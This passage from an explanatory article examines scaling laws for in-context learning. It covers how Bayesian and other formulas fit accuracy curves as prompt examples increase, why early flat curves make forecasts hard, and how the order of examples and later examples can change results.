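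Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments. Uncertainty also didn't change with more data the way it should in Bayesian learning, and they conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. This removes a reason to trust Arora and colleagues' formula beyond the range of prompts on which it has been tested. The formula may still be usable for forecasts, since a formula can describe an average curve without describing the process behind it.

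### What the fitted parameters showed

The parameters of the Bayesian law have meanings that the constants in the other formulas lack. On the artificial language, the estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes, which matched the training data. The efficiency $K$ generally rose with the length of the examples, particularly in larger models, which makes sense because a longer example contains more information about the process that generated it.

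The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes. After a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models, the prior shifted abruptly towards that process. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of each task mostly intact. The law became less accurate with heavier training, as did the other three laws. Its average error on complete curves rose from about 0.034 after the smallest reported amount of training to 0.111 after the largest.

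Whether training changed the model's prior or its knowledge affects how many examples a user needs. In the worked example, a prior ten times lower would delay the switch by about 21 examples. If training had instead lowered $P_+$, the model would be less likely to give the new rule's answer even with unlimited examples.

Arora and colleagues also fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Two of the benchmarks, CREAK and LogiQA, tested ordinary abilities. CREAK asks whether statements about the world are true, and LogiQA has multiple-choice questions that require logical reasoning. For each model and benchmark, the four formulas' errors differed by less than 0.003, except for Gemma 2B on CREAK, where the Bayesian law had an error of 0.1362 and the other three formulas each had an error of 0.1277.

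These formulas were fitted to complete curves, so the fits don't show whether any of them can predict real models' results on long prompts from their results on short ones. The researchers also left out the last 10% of each context window because many models got worse there. That is reasonable for studying how models learn, but a user with a very long prompt would still face the decline.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and concluded that post-training mainly lowered the priors of unwanted behaviours. On CREAK, though, the fitted $P_+$ was 53% for the base model and 89% for the tuned one, so the two versions differed in more than their priors.

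The efficiency estimates for LogiQA are harder to believe. $K$ was 0.03 for the base model and 1.54 for the tuned one, a 46-fold difference. All four formulas had the same error, 0.1278, on the tuned model's curve, which is what we would expect if the examples had hardly changed its answers. Many values of $K$ fit a nearly flat curve almost equally well.

### When the curve is still flat

Measuring a strong default with a few examples has the same problem. The table compares the earlier learner (middle column) with two others. In all three, the new rule gives the labels in the prompt a probability of 90% and the default gives them 10%. Each entry is the probability of the new rule's label.

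| Examples | Prior 0.01%, $K=0.2$ | Prior 1%, $K=0.05$ | Prior 1%, $K=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 10.3% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 18.1% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| 32 | 89.4% | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 64 | 90.0% | 83.6% | 13.2% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 21.5% |

At eight examples, the learner with the lowest prior gives the new rule's label a probability of 10.3%, the lowest of the three learners, yet it switches first, after 21 examples. The learner with the lowest $K$ needs 210. Telling the learners apart at eight examples would require measurements with a standard error well below one percentage point. It would also require knowing exactly how much probability the default gives to the new rule's label, because the default contributes most of the roughly 10% at the start.

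Small mistakes in estimating $K$ also have large effects. The crossover point is

$$n^* = \frac{\log(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K\log(P_+/P_-)}$$

so an estimate of $K$ that is half the true value doubles the forecast. Once the curve has started to bend, the forecast becomes much easier. A test with 32 examples would separate all three learners at once, without any formula.

Forecasts have also worked where there was no default to override. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) tested twelve versions of Llama-2 with up to 511 examples. Their formula for performance multiplies a term that rises with training compute by one that rises with prompt length. Both terms level off, and a penalty applies when the prompt is too long for the model. They fitted the formula to results from prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and used it to predict performance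 on longer ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation.

This is good evidence that results from short prompts can predict results from long ones on ordinary tasks. But 10,000 tokens is already a long prompt, and Montgomery and colleagues found that the gains from examples levelled off quickly. Predicting that a curve will stay level is easier than predicting when a flat one will start to rise. The survey *Context Scaling* (2026) describes the available laws for prompt length as restricted, and Montgomery and colleagues' formula is one of its main examples.

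### When later examples count differently

Even a precise estimate of $K$ would give a wrong forecast if later examples weren't equivalent to the first ones. The Bayesian law's derivation assumes that all examples are identical, so it doesn't cover prompts that mix ambiguous and disambiguating ones. In the simplest extension, ambiguous examples have no effect, so if a quarter of the examples disambiguate, the effective $K$ is a quarter as large. A user who tested eight disambiguating examples and then wrote a long prompt with this mixture would expect the middle learner in the table to switch at 42 examples, but it would need 168. Contradicting examples would delay the switch further.

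The order of the examples matters too. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) arranged 64 worked examples of a maths task so that the concepts progressed smoothly, which improved accuracy by up to 5.42 percentage points. A formula based only on the number of examples cannot predict that gain.

An example may also count for less the later it comes in the prompt. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas Arora and colleagues' law gives every example the same weight. If the growth does slow, a forecast that extends the initial rate will overestimate the evidence from a long prompt.

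Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured a similar slowdown in small Transformers that learned wave-like functions from noisy examples. They counted how many examples a Transformer and a Bayes-optimal learner each needed to reach the same level of error. The Transformer needed about as many as the optimal learner when the target error was easy to reach, but often 1.5 times as many when it was demanding. These models had no default preference to override, so the slowdown probably isn't specific to overriding one.

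The model that does better on a short prompt can do worse on a long one. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares a Qwen model with one given further pretraining to learn from many examples. On a classification dataset called sylvine, Qwen scored 60.7% with eight examples and the other model scored 55.7%. With 512 examples, Qwen scored 59.9% and the other model 84.0%. The extra examples did contain useful information, because a random forest, a standard statistical method, improved from 59.9% to 90.7% over the same range.

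Whether prompting or fine-tuning works better can also change with the number of examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, prompting with three examples did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse.

A model can also get worse suddenly after a long, steady improvement. On shuttle, another dataset in *MachineLearningLM*, the model with further pretraining scored 87.6% with 32 examples and 96.3% with 256, but only about 82% with 512. None of the four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared could have predicted this drop, because in each of them extra evidence for the right answer can only help.
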